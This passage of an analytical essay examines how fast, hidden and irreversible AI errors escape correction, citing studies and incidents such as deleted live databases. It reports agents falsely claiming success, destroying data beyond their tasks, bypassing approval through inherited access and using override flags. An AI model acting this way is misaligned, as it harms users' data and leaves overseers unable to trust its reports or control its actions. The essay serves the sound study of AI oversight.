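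Knight had built automatic stops for other trading systems, but these did not protect the router, and neither did the SEC's new rule on automated trading. One trading group's strategies shut down when they exceeded limits on profit and loss. After another desk lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on leftover test data, Knight changed that desk's system to stop quoting prices after its first trade. But Knight did not ask whether its other systems needed similar protection, and its compliance review had concluded that its controls met the SEC's rule.

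The threshold for a halt also has to be right. US markets once had a circuit breaker that tripped when the Dow Jones index fell by 350 points. It tripped in October 1997, when the index was down only 4.54%, a fall it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. The SEC found little evidence of the kind of trouble that would justify a halt and concluded that the thresholds had to be much higher. The length of a pause can also be wrong. After the flash crash, an advisory committee said that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news hit the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

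In the file deletion, a cap on the number of deletions might have worked. The old mirror held 7,332 files, so a limit of 8,000 would have left room for the intended job. If the script deleted files at an even pace, the cap would have stopped it after about 15 seconds and saved at least 40,000 of the live files. Somebody would have had to count the files and set the cap beforehand. A rule allowing deletions only inside the mirror's folder might have failed, because a file reached through a junction can appear to be inside it. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files its commands can touch, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows without an added Linux environment.

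A limit also has to be outside the agent's control. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in its instructions against other requests instead of treating it as a boundary it cannot cross. Even a real boundary can fail if the agent has permission to pass it. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but in December 2025 its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed that requirement and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

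Thresholds are easiest to choose where harm builds up in something software can count, such as dollars, trades or deleted files. Automatic limits can make these fast errors much less dangerous. The fast errors that get past these limits will mostly be ones nobody thought to measure. In DeepMind's example of an AI system that develops a harmful technology without recognizing the danger, it is hard to identify a number that should trigger a circuit breaker.

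## Errors that leave no visible sign

An error is hidden if it produces no signal that its overseers would notice in the time they have to respond, however long that is. Knight Capital, for example, had time to fix its faulty code before the code did any damage, but the staff didn't read the emails that described the problem.

If nobody notices an error, its harm can keep growing. The error also goes uncounted, which makes the correction rate look better than it is.

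### Harm that builds up while nobody looks

Over eight weeks, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documented 22 failures that raised no usable alarm in a real personal assistant system, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, and nearly all of them kept passing through most of the incidents. People discovered about 70% of the silent failures when they read the system's messages and thought something looked wrong. The delays before discovery ranged from 13 hours to 60 days. A faulty agent that corrupts 100 customer records a day would corrupt about 54 records in 13 hours and 6,000 in 60 days.

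In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive were failing because the operating system denied the scheduled jobs access to the disk. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which made it look as if nothing was wrong. A failed backup does no harm until somebody needs it, so an error like this can remove a safeguard long before the accident it was meant to guard against.

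Language models can also turn an error into something that looks like good work. In another of Wu's incidents, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a bug saved the error messages in the place a later job read news from. The language model running that job wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest.

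Wu found that noticing a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. In the response-window model, the average response time is therefore almost entirely the time it takes to notice the error. If people took 60 days on average to notice a kind of error, they would correct fewer than 2% of the ones with a one-day window, even if each repair took a minute.

Wu studied a single system and helped run it, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The study also includes only failures that someone eventually found. It omits any that were still undetected when it ended, which may include those with the longest delays before detection.

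### How undetected errors raise the apparent correction rate

An organization can calculate its correction rate only from the errors it knows about. Capture–recapture is a statistical method for estimating how many errors the organization has missed. Biologists use it to count wild animals by marking and releasing some, then checking how many animals in a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used it to estimate the number of bugs in a program, according to *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018).

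Suppose two reviewers separately check the same piece of work. One finds 90 errors, the other finds 80, and 72 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer has found 72 of the second reviewer's 80 errors, or 90%. If the first reviewer finds 90% of all errors, then the 90 on that list are 90% of the total:

Estimated total = 90 × 80 / 72 = 100

Together the reviewers found 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different errors, so they seem to have missed only two. Fixing all 98 would then appear to give a correction rate of 98%.

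But suppose the work contained 20 more errors of a kind that neither reviewer could see. The two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 120, and the true correction rate 98 out of 120, or 82%. The lists can't be used to put an upper limit on the number of such errors.

| Errors invisible to both reviewers | Estimated total | True total | Apparent correction rate | True correction rate |
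|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 100 | 120 | 98% | 82% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 98% | 49% |
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 98% | 10% |

The estimate can also be far too low even when reviewers could find every error. In one hypothetical case, there are 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding an obvious error and a 10% chance of finding a subtle one. On average, each finds 100 errors and they share 82, so the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122. Together they find 118 errors, which is 97% of the estimated total but only 59% of the actual 200.

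The cause is a covariance, as it was in the calculation of expected disasters. Let a be the chance that the first reviewer finds a given error, b the chance that the second does, and N the true number of errors. If the reviewers work separately, then for large N:

Estimated total ≈ N × (mean a) × (mean b) / mean of (a × b)

If the errors that are hard for one reviewer are also hard for the other, the covariance of a and b is positive, so the mean of a × b is larger than the product of the two means and the estimate is too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which examines records of deaths at work in Norway, describes the same bias. When one authority learns of a death and informs another, the death is likely to enter both registers, and the large overlap makes the registers look more complete than they are.

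Some versions of the method allow for some errors being harder to find than others. These can reduce the bias, but they still depend on an assumption about the errors that nobody found. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that no data can test this assumption, and that models that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. It advises against publishing any estimate unless there is a good reason for the assumption.

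### Whether a second AI reviewer helps

Companies often use one AI model to check another's work, so it matters whether different models miss the same things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It warns that AI judges could therefore become more biased towards models like themselves, and panels of AI judges less independent. A model is probably less likely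 to recognize a mistake it would make itself, so agreement between two AI reviewers may be weak evidence that they missed little.

One way to avoid guessing how many errors there are is to plant a known number. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) did this with 100 errors in scientific papers. The best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71. All the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two specialized reviewing services raised the total to 93, leaving seven errors that no system caught.

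An overall detection rate can also hide a weakness. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, but its rate was 80% for one type of error and 22% for another. If real papers contained mostly the second type, the 60% figure would greatly overstate how many errors it catches. These tests also include only errors that somebody thought to plant, so they cannot measure how often reviewers miss the kinds that nobody has imagined.

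### What hospitals missed

Hospitals are one of the few places where ordinary error reports can be compared with a more thorough search. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared a review of 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals with the hospitals' four systems for incident reports, complaints and legal claims. Nurses and doctors reviewing the records had found 498 cases in which medical care injured a patient. Only 18 of these, or 3.6%, appeared in any of the four systems.

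The gap is smaller in the United States but still large. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that hospitals' own systems had missed half of the harm events that its reviewers identified. TechTarget puts the figure at 49%, down from 86% in the inspector general's 2012 report. Staff may have noticed some of the missed events without reporting them, but a correction rate calculated from the records would leave out those events either way.

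Severe harm may be harder to overlook, and the Dutch results offer slight support for this. On a seven-point scale, the events in the reporting systems had an average severity of 5.33, compared with 4.49 for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 18 reported events, the study had about a one in three chance of detecting it. Even if severe harm is easier to notice, people have to notice the error before the harm is permanent, and they can miss the error that starts a disaster even when the disaster itself is obvious.

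A good track record can also make people less careful. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that repeated good experiences with an AI system can increase people's reliance on it faster than the evidence justifies, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance. If people then check less, they miss more errors, and the record looks even better. The paper is a perspective piece with no new measurements, so it does not establish how often this happens.

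### How 2,518 agent runs went wrong

In a September 2026 study, Rahman and colleagues examined agents' mistakes in 2,518 runs on standard tests. Agents used a computer through a text terminal in 1,851 runs, fixed problems in real software in 565, and analyzed biological data in 102. Software and terminal runs averaged around 30 steps, and some reached 200.

Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A decision counted as a mistake if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from solving the task. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether there was a mistake and where it was. AI judges then read each agent's later reasoning to see whether it acknowledged that it had gone wrong.

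The earlier figures, recovery in 30.5% of runs and no detection in 38.5%, cover the 1,122 runs in which the annotators could identify a first mistake. When an agent noticed its mistake, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs (83.5% in one of the paper's charts), the last step looked correct on its own. Someone who checked only the end of the run would probably see no sign of what had gone wrong. But the annotators judged whether the last step was correct, not whether it would mislead a user.

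*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined what agents told users after failing, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and about 48% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that independent checks make failures much harder to hide, although Advani warns that the telecom tasks may differ in other ways too.

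Rahman and colleagues also found a large difference between software work and terminal work:

| | Software engineering | Computer use through a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never noticed its first mistake | 76% | less than half |
| Agent solved the task after its first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs whose last step looked correct | 70.7% | 87.6% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
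| Chance of a wrong step after another wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |

The researchers attribute the difference to feedback. In software work, tests revealed faults and confirmed repairs, while agents working in a terminal had less feedback. Within each setting, the recovery rates of agents that noticed their mistake and agents that did not differed by at most two percentage points. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and is low mainly because most of the runs used a terminal.

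These were test tasks with no human supervisor, and many of the agents used older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The rates could be quite different for current models with a human supervising. The researchers call the findings on recovery and noticing "directional". The figures for first mistakes leave out about 43% of the failed runs because those runs had no single decisive mistake.

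### Unsafe actions in successful runs

An agent can complete its task and still do damage. In one run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the test scored the run as solved.

Rahman and colleagues looked for such cases by searching all the runs for keywords that might indicate an unsafe action, then having an AI judge read each candidate in the context of its whole run. The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. The judge classed 75% as irreversible. The most common were 19 file overwrites, 17 data deletions and 13 cases of destroying a database.

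The human annotators had marked 54% of these actions as correct steps. They were looking for mistakes that led away from solving the task, and deleting someone's data to free up space may not be one. A careful reviewer can therefore miss an error while checking for something else.

The 75% is not an estimate of how many AI errors are irreversible, because the audit looked for destructive actions, which are especially likely to be irreversible. Its keyword search could also have missed other kinds of harm. The AI judges disagreed about how common the problem was, with each finding irreversible, destructive actions in between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs, or about 0.3% to 1.2%. The audit is better evidence that success rates can conceal serious harm than of how often they do.

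### The warning signs that human mistakes give

People have long experience of guessing when others will make mistakes. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that human errors tend to cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may well admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, which is why casinos rotate their dealers.

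Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors seem to come at random, on easy subjects as well as hard ones, and that the models are just as confident when wrong as when right. A reviewer who checks only the difficult parts, or only the answers that sound unsure, could miss many of these errors.

Confidence now varies greatly between models. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly instead of responding "I don't know". In results from autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of these questions and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 59%. So some current models do give the warning that Schneier and Sanders found missing, at least on factual questions.

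Agents' mistakes also cluster in time. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Schneier and Sanders were writing about clusters around subjects, so this finding doesn't contradict them. One visible mistake is therefore a good reason to check everything that follows, but this pattern doesn't help anyone find the first mistake.

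### Tests and trained checkers

The best reply to these worries is that an agent doesn't have to notice its own errors if something else catches them. Most of the software runs in which an agent made a mistake still succeeded because tests caught it, and developers can write more tests. For example, a bank could compare an agent's transfers with its ledger, and a shop could confirm that a promised refund had reached the customer.

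Tests, like automatic limits, detect only what their designers chose to measure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs by coding agents and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which code could pass its tests while containing a security flaw. The study used tasks chosen for their relevance to security, so the rate of about 17% may not apply to ordinary programming.

An agent may also ignore a check that works. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied cases in which an outside service returned a wrong number with no error message. When the agent received a warning that the number had failed a check, it still reported the number in 64.4% of runs. When the software running the agent withheld the number, only 1.7% of the answers were wrong. The agent often could not give an answer, which is a real drawback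 but usually less harmful than acting on a false figure.

Trained checkers are another promising approach. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on finding the first mistake in failed runs. The best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the human annotations, and it located mistakes better than the leading models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on one set of software tasks.

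Advani had similar results with a simple statistical detector. When people could review a tenth of the conversations, the detector caught 72% of the false claims of success, while the best AI judge caught 13%. Half of the conversations the detector flagged were false alarms, which is tolerable if a person reviews them.

These results suggest that hidden errors can be detected, but they have limits where the stakes are high. Choosing the best of several attempts works in a test environment, where failed attempts do no harm, but it would not help if one attempt had already deleted a live database. Scout also learned from the same kind of annotations that marked more than half of the unsafe actions as correct, so it may have learned to accept similar actions.

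A trained checker also needs examples of the errors it is meant to find. Advani's detectors did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, but 50 to 100 new examples of each outcome recovered much of the loss. Wu found a similar pattern in a review of 15 incidents. The existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but checks added afterwards would block at least a partial repeat of 13. In 12 of the 15, the original checks failed because nobody had thought of that kind of problem.

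## Errors that cannot be undone

An error is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects by any acceptable means. People who notice one in progress can only prevent further harm. If all the harm happens at once, W in the response-window model is zero, so the chance of correction is also zero however fast people respond, and the only protection is to prevent the error.

### Small chances, many times over

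Prevention has to work every time, which becomes harder as the number of actions grows. Let q be the chance that a single action causes an irreversible loss, and n the number of actions. Each action is safe with probability 1 − q. If the actions are independent, all n are safe with probability (1 − q)^n. Therefore:

Chance of at least one irreversible loss = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in a million and n is 1,000,000, the chance of at least one loss is about 63%. The expected number of losses is one, with about a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. An agent that takes 100 actions per task reaches a million actions after 10,000 tasks, which a large company could get through quickly.

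If backups let people recover from 99% of the losses, only 1% are irreversible, so q falls to one in 100 million.

| Number of actions | No loss is recoverable | 99% of losses are recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | nearly 100% | 9.5% |
| 100,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

Better recovery therefore allows 100 times as many actions at the same risk, but the risk still accumulates as actions are repeated. The formula also keeps q fixed. In practice, people usually change something after a loss, which lowers q for later actions. That works only if they can still make changes after the first loss.

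### Degrees of reversibility

Whether people can undo an error often depends on what they did before it happened. The owner of a deleted file, for example, can restore it only if somebody backed it up. But nobody can make a recipient unread an email, as Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from AI agents' mistakes.

Several backups help most if they fail for different reasons. If two backups each have a 5% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 400. But if one command can delete the original and both backups, neither backup protects against that command.

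Recovery also takes time and money. A company that gets its data back after 30 hours still couldn't serve its customers during that time, and nothing can reverse that. An error that a large firm can afford to reverse may be irreversible for a small one.

Irreversible errors aren't always severe. Sending an email with a typo can't be undone but is usually harmless, so the estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible doesn't measure how many are dangerous. An error that can be reversed may still cause permanent harm. Engineers may restore power within hours of a cut, but by then some people who depend on medical equipment could have died.

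Agents can be bad at judging which actions are reversible and at reversing them. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The agent did not notice that its command to create the folder had failed, and it destroyed the files one by one by trying to move them there. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need to rely on people and systems outside the agent.

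### Four deleted databases

Several agents deleted live databases in 2025 and 2026, and these cases show how permanent such losses turned out to be.

Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, Replit's agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while working for Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur. The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The main missing safeguard was a separation between the development database and the live one. Replit added this afterwards, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

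In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live system, including its database. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and other records from online courses, according to Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that builds and destroys cloud systems according to a file that lists their parts. To remove some duplicates, Claude Code told Terraform to destroy everything listed in the file it had loaded, but that was an old file that listed the live system.

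The command deleted the automatic backups too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had not turned on deletion protection or kept any backups outside Terraform's control. Claude had advised against combining the new project with the old one, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

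In the PocketOS case of April 2026, the agent was working in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent later told the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane first reported that three months of car-rental reservations were lost, but Railway, the hosting company, restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

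Railway had not yet added a delay to such deletions, nobody had to confirm this one, and the agent's access was not restricted. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. Abdelwahab writes that the token gave the maximum possible access because Railway's website did not make it obvious how to create a narrower one. The deletion also made PocketOS's ordinary backups appear to be gone, but Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for events such as fires and hardware failures, whether or not a customer has asked for backups.

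In the July 2026 case, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of their personal website and let it run commands without approval. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that the agent wiped all 22 tables within about ten minutes. The tables held user data, reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools and other content. Backups preserved only part of the data. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

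The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma use a "shadow database", a scratch copy that they erase at the start of every run. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma erased the live data. Madden (2026), writing for the company behind Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool erases a shadow database without asking first. A separate test database, or read-only access to the live one, would have prevented the loss.

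Madden argues that warnings are a weak protection against agents. When a warning stops an automated command, the error message often includes the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task may use that option. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 tables deleted. Prisma's latest version therefore has no reset command and no shadow database. Madden is promoting that version, but the reasoning is sound, since a tool can't carry out a command it doesn't have. Madden acknowledges that an agent with the database's password can still bypass the tool.

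### Whether reports of permanent loss held up

The early reports of permanent loss in these four cases were mostly wrong, often because the people and agents making them didn't know about every backup. PocketOS's agent called its own deletion "irreversible" (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). In the study by Rahman and colleagues, an AI judge classed three-quarters of 65 unsafe actions as irreversible. It could have made similar mistakes if it didn't know about every backup.

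Other reports were partly right. In November 2025, Google's Antigravity wiped a user's drive partition. The user never recovered the deleted files, but most of them were also on another drive, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). The loss of the Swedish television season was real, but apparently not caused by an AI error. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. Editing the season again pushed its launch into 2027.

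These famous cases probably make recovery look easier than it is. Crane's post about PocketOS had more than 6.8 million views, and Railway's chief executive stepped in personally. Less than two weeks earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same route and asked for help on the company's forum, in a thread titled *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the forum later closed the thread for inactivity, with no recovery recorded. Railway may have had a disaster backup in that case too, so recovery could have depended on who heard about the deletion.

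Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on its type. After the PocketOS incident, a children's education business asked Railway for the same kind of rescue when someone had deleted tables from inside its database. The mistake was similar, but a reply in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called this a very different case, because Railway's safeguards were only for the loss of a whole volume.

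The optimists can fairly claim that engineers choose how reversible many digital errors are. Railway added its 48-hour delay, and Grigorev's new system copies the database every night and checks that the copy works. Both measures work without making the agent more reliable. But they depend on keeping a copy or delaying the effect, and for some actions neither is possible.

### Bostrom's argument about trial and error

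A database owner can lose all their data once and add better backups afterwards. People cannot manage every risk this way, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002).

Bostrom classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is a personal, "endurable" risk because its owner can recover, while a fatal car crash is personal and "terminal". An existential risk is global and terminal.

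People learned to handle most dangers by trial and error. Bostrom's examples include poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. These killed many people, but survivors could work out what had gone wrong and take more care. Nobody could learn from an existential disaster in this way, so people would have to foresee the danger and prevent it the first time.

The argument assumes that a mistake on this scale is possible and that people could not learn enough from smaller failures to prevent it. A skeptic can reply that smaller failures of the same kind usually come first, so people can learn from them. For example, a dangerous flaw in an AI system might cause many minor accidents before a major one.

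An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies supports part of this reply. It criticizes Bostrom for concentrating on total annihilation and argues that a disaster killing a substantial part of humanity is much more likely. If so, a partial disaster would probably come before a total one. But that partial disaster would itself be a catastrophe, and to prevent it, people would have to learn from something much smaller.

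A simple calculation shows what the reply requires. Suppose that small failures of some kind happen a times as often as final ones, at random and independently. The chance that the first failure is small is a/(a + 1), and the chance that at least k small failures come before the first final one is:

[a/(a + 1)]^k

If small failures are 20 times as common as catastrophic ones, there is about a 95% chance of at least one warning before the first catastrophe. If people need ten warnings before they fix the problem, the chance of getting them all in time falls to about 61%. Whether small failures give enough warning therefore depends on how quickly people learn as well as on how common those failures are.

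Railway's experience is a small example of slow learning. A Railway employee described the missing delay on the forum before the PocketOS deletion, but the company added the delay only afterwards. Its chief executive told ABC News that the improvements were already in development. The Replit deletion had also received wide publicity nine months before the PocketOS deletion. Companies can also learn from near misses, but only if someone acts on them.

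Some disasters may happen without smaller ones first to warn of them. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely learn from a smaller fire of this kind, so they had to rely on calculation. Scientists now know that such a fire was physically impossible. An organism that spreads between people can pose a similar problem. If each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, an outbreak dies out. A slightly more contagious version could keep spreading, so several harmless leaks might make a dangerous one seem less likely than it is.

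Bostrom also describes a mistake that did give a warning. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control pest mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspect that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The skeptic is right that a small failure came first here, but the researchers quickly published their work, so people who learned of the danger could also learn how to make a more dangerous virus.

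Bostrom agrees with DeepMind's researchers that accidents are a smaller concern than misuse, at least for nanotechnology, the building of machines on the scale of molecules. Careful engineers could seal such machines in or make them depend on a rare chemical, but Bostrom worries that people may not take these precautions. Engineers can build nuclear reactors that cannot destroy the planet, but governments built large nuclear arsenals and kept them ready for rapid launch, which created a risk of accidental war.

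### What a catastrophic mistake would have to involve

A lost database is far from a catastrophe. In Bostrom's scheme, it is closest to the stolen car. The Replit database held records on about 1,200 executives. Grey and Segerie set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million people, about 670,000 times as many, and those people would suffer much worse harm than a lost record.

Deleting more files would not necessarily bring an agent closer to that threshold. In all these cases, the agent damaged only what it could reach, and something out of its reach usually survived, such as Railway's offsite backups or the copy that Amazon's staff found. Wiping out records that hospitals or banks depend on could do much more harm, but people could still begin repairs as soon as the deletion stopped.

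An irreversible, catastrophic mistake would probably need effects that continue after someone switches off the AI system. A deletion script stops when its program ends, but an organism can keep reproducing, and a military strike can provoke retaliation. The mistake would also have to affect something that people cannot replace, such as the biosphere, rather than a database with a backup copy in another building.

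The AI system would also need some way to affect the physical world. It might control laboratory equipment or weapons directly, or give advice to people who don't see the danger in following it. DeepMind's two main worries about mistakes, original research and military use, could meet all these conditions. In the example of mirror life, an AI system might help scientists create an organism that they couldn't recall once it escaped. The scientists would still have to build it and fail to contain it, so the AI system's error would be only one of several failures.

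Such opportunities are much rarer than chances to delete a file, so n is far smaller in the formula for repeated exposure. Suppose AI systems take 1,000 actions a year that could start an irreversible catastrophe. If q is one in a million, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.1% a year and 5% over 50 years. If q is one in 10,000, the chance is about 10% a year and over 99% over 50 years. These numbers are invented. The real ones cannot be estimated from the record of deleted databases, because q depends on precautions in laboratories and armed forces, not on how companies back up their data.

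## Whether protection is stronger where the stakes are higher

Skeptics expect people to guard dangerous AI actions more closely than others, just as hospitals take more care over surgery than over newsletters and armed forces guard nuclear weapons more closely than trucks. If people do this, they will correct severe errors more often than minor ones. The covariance in the earlier formula will then be positive, and the average correction rate will make AI look more dangerous than it is.

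Protection may be stronger where the stakes are higher, but not by enough to offset the greater risk. Suppose an uncorrected error in a laboratory is 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster as one in an office. If the office staff correct 99% of errors and the laboratory staff correct 99.9%, laboratory errors go uncorrected a tenth as often, but each error made there is still 100 times as likely to end in disaster. The laboratory staff would have to correct 99.999% to bring the risk per error down to the office's level.

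### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the skeptics' view at length in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think people and organizations can stay in control of it. They say the companies that build and use AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and list many tools for doing so.

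Some of these tools come from older kinds of engineering. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. Under the principle of "least privilege", each person or program gets only the access needed for its task. Others are newer, such as training an agent to refer a decision to a person when the agent is unsure or the risk is high.

Least privilege is especially useful against fast and hidden errors because it works even if nobody notices them. An agent with no access to a database can't delete it. But this protection only works if somebody sets the limits. PocketOS's agent could delete a live database because it found an access token with the maximum possible permissions.

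Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They want regulation where market forces are too weak. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes.

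They contrast this with social media, where neither the market nor regulators did enough. After a car crash, it is fairly easy to tell whether the car failed, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds cause. Hidden AI errors could resemble the social media case. If nobody can trace a harm to the system that caused it, the company responsible has little financial reason to prevent the next one.

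A company's incentive to prevent harm also weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion is considering an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million. A $2 million precaution that removes the risk would be well worth it for society, but would cost the company more than it could expect to save. Fear of losses can therefore make companies more careful as the stakes rise, but only up to a point well below a catastrophe. A law that requires the precaution does not have this limit.

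Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar problem. A company could be so large and powerful that it "might take down civilization with it" before its carelessness put it out of business. In their example, one AI agent controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, causing catastrophically widespread data loss. They reply that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the possibility of accidents, and they favor decentralization. But decentralized ownership may not fully solve the problem if many separate companies build their agents on the same few models.

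They also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. But military use is one of the two areas where DeepMind's researchers worry most about mistakes, so the argument leaves out one of the places where an honest error could do the most harm.

### Proving a system in less critical work

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, an AI system would have to perform reliably "in less critical contexts" long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They are discussing misalignment, and their point is about misread commands, not mistakes in general. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this too literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

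The argument is persuasive for misread commands. A system that takes instructions too literally will probably do so in many kinds of work, so its users are likely to notice while little is at stake. Other mistakes may occur only where the stakes are high. An agent could book meeting rooms perfectly for years without anyone learning how well it would work in a hospital, where staff pass on much of the important information by word of mouth.

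Good results in less critical work come mostly from typical cases. If u is the share of tasks that are unusual, then:

Overall failure rate = (1 − u) × (failure rate on ordinary tasks) + u × (failure rate on unusual tasks)

For example, an agent might fail on 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 20% of unusual ones. In a trial where 1 task in 1,000 is unusual, it would fail on 0.12% of tasks. In a critical job where 1 task in 20 is unusual, the same agent would fail on about 1.1%, a rate nine times as high.

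The trial result applies to the critical job if both jobs contain the same mix of tasks. If they don't, testers can still predict the failure rate in the critical job, provided they know its mix and have measured the agent's performance on unusual tasks separately. A trial of 1,000 tasks would contain only about one unusual task, and the agent would have an 80% chance of getting it right. Testers would do better to seek out unusual tasks than to run a longer trial of the same kind.

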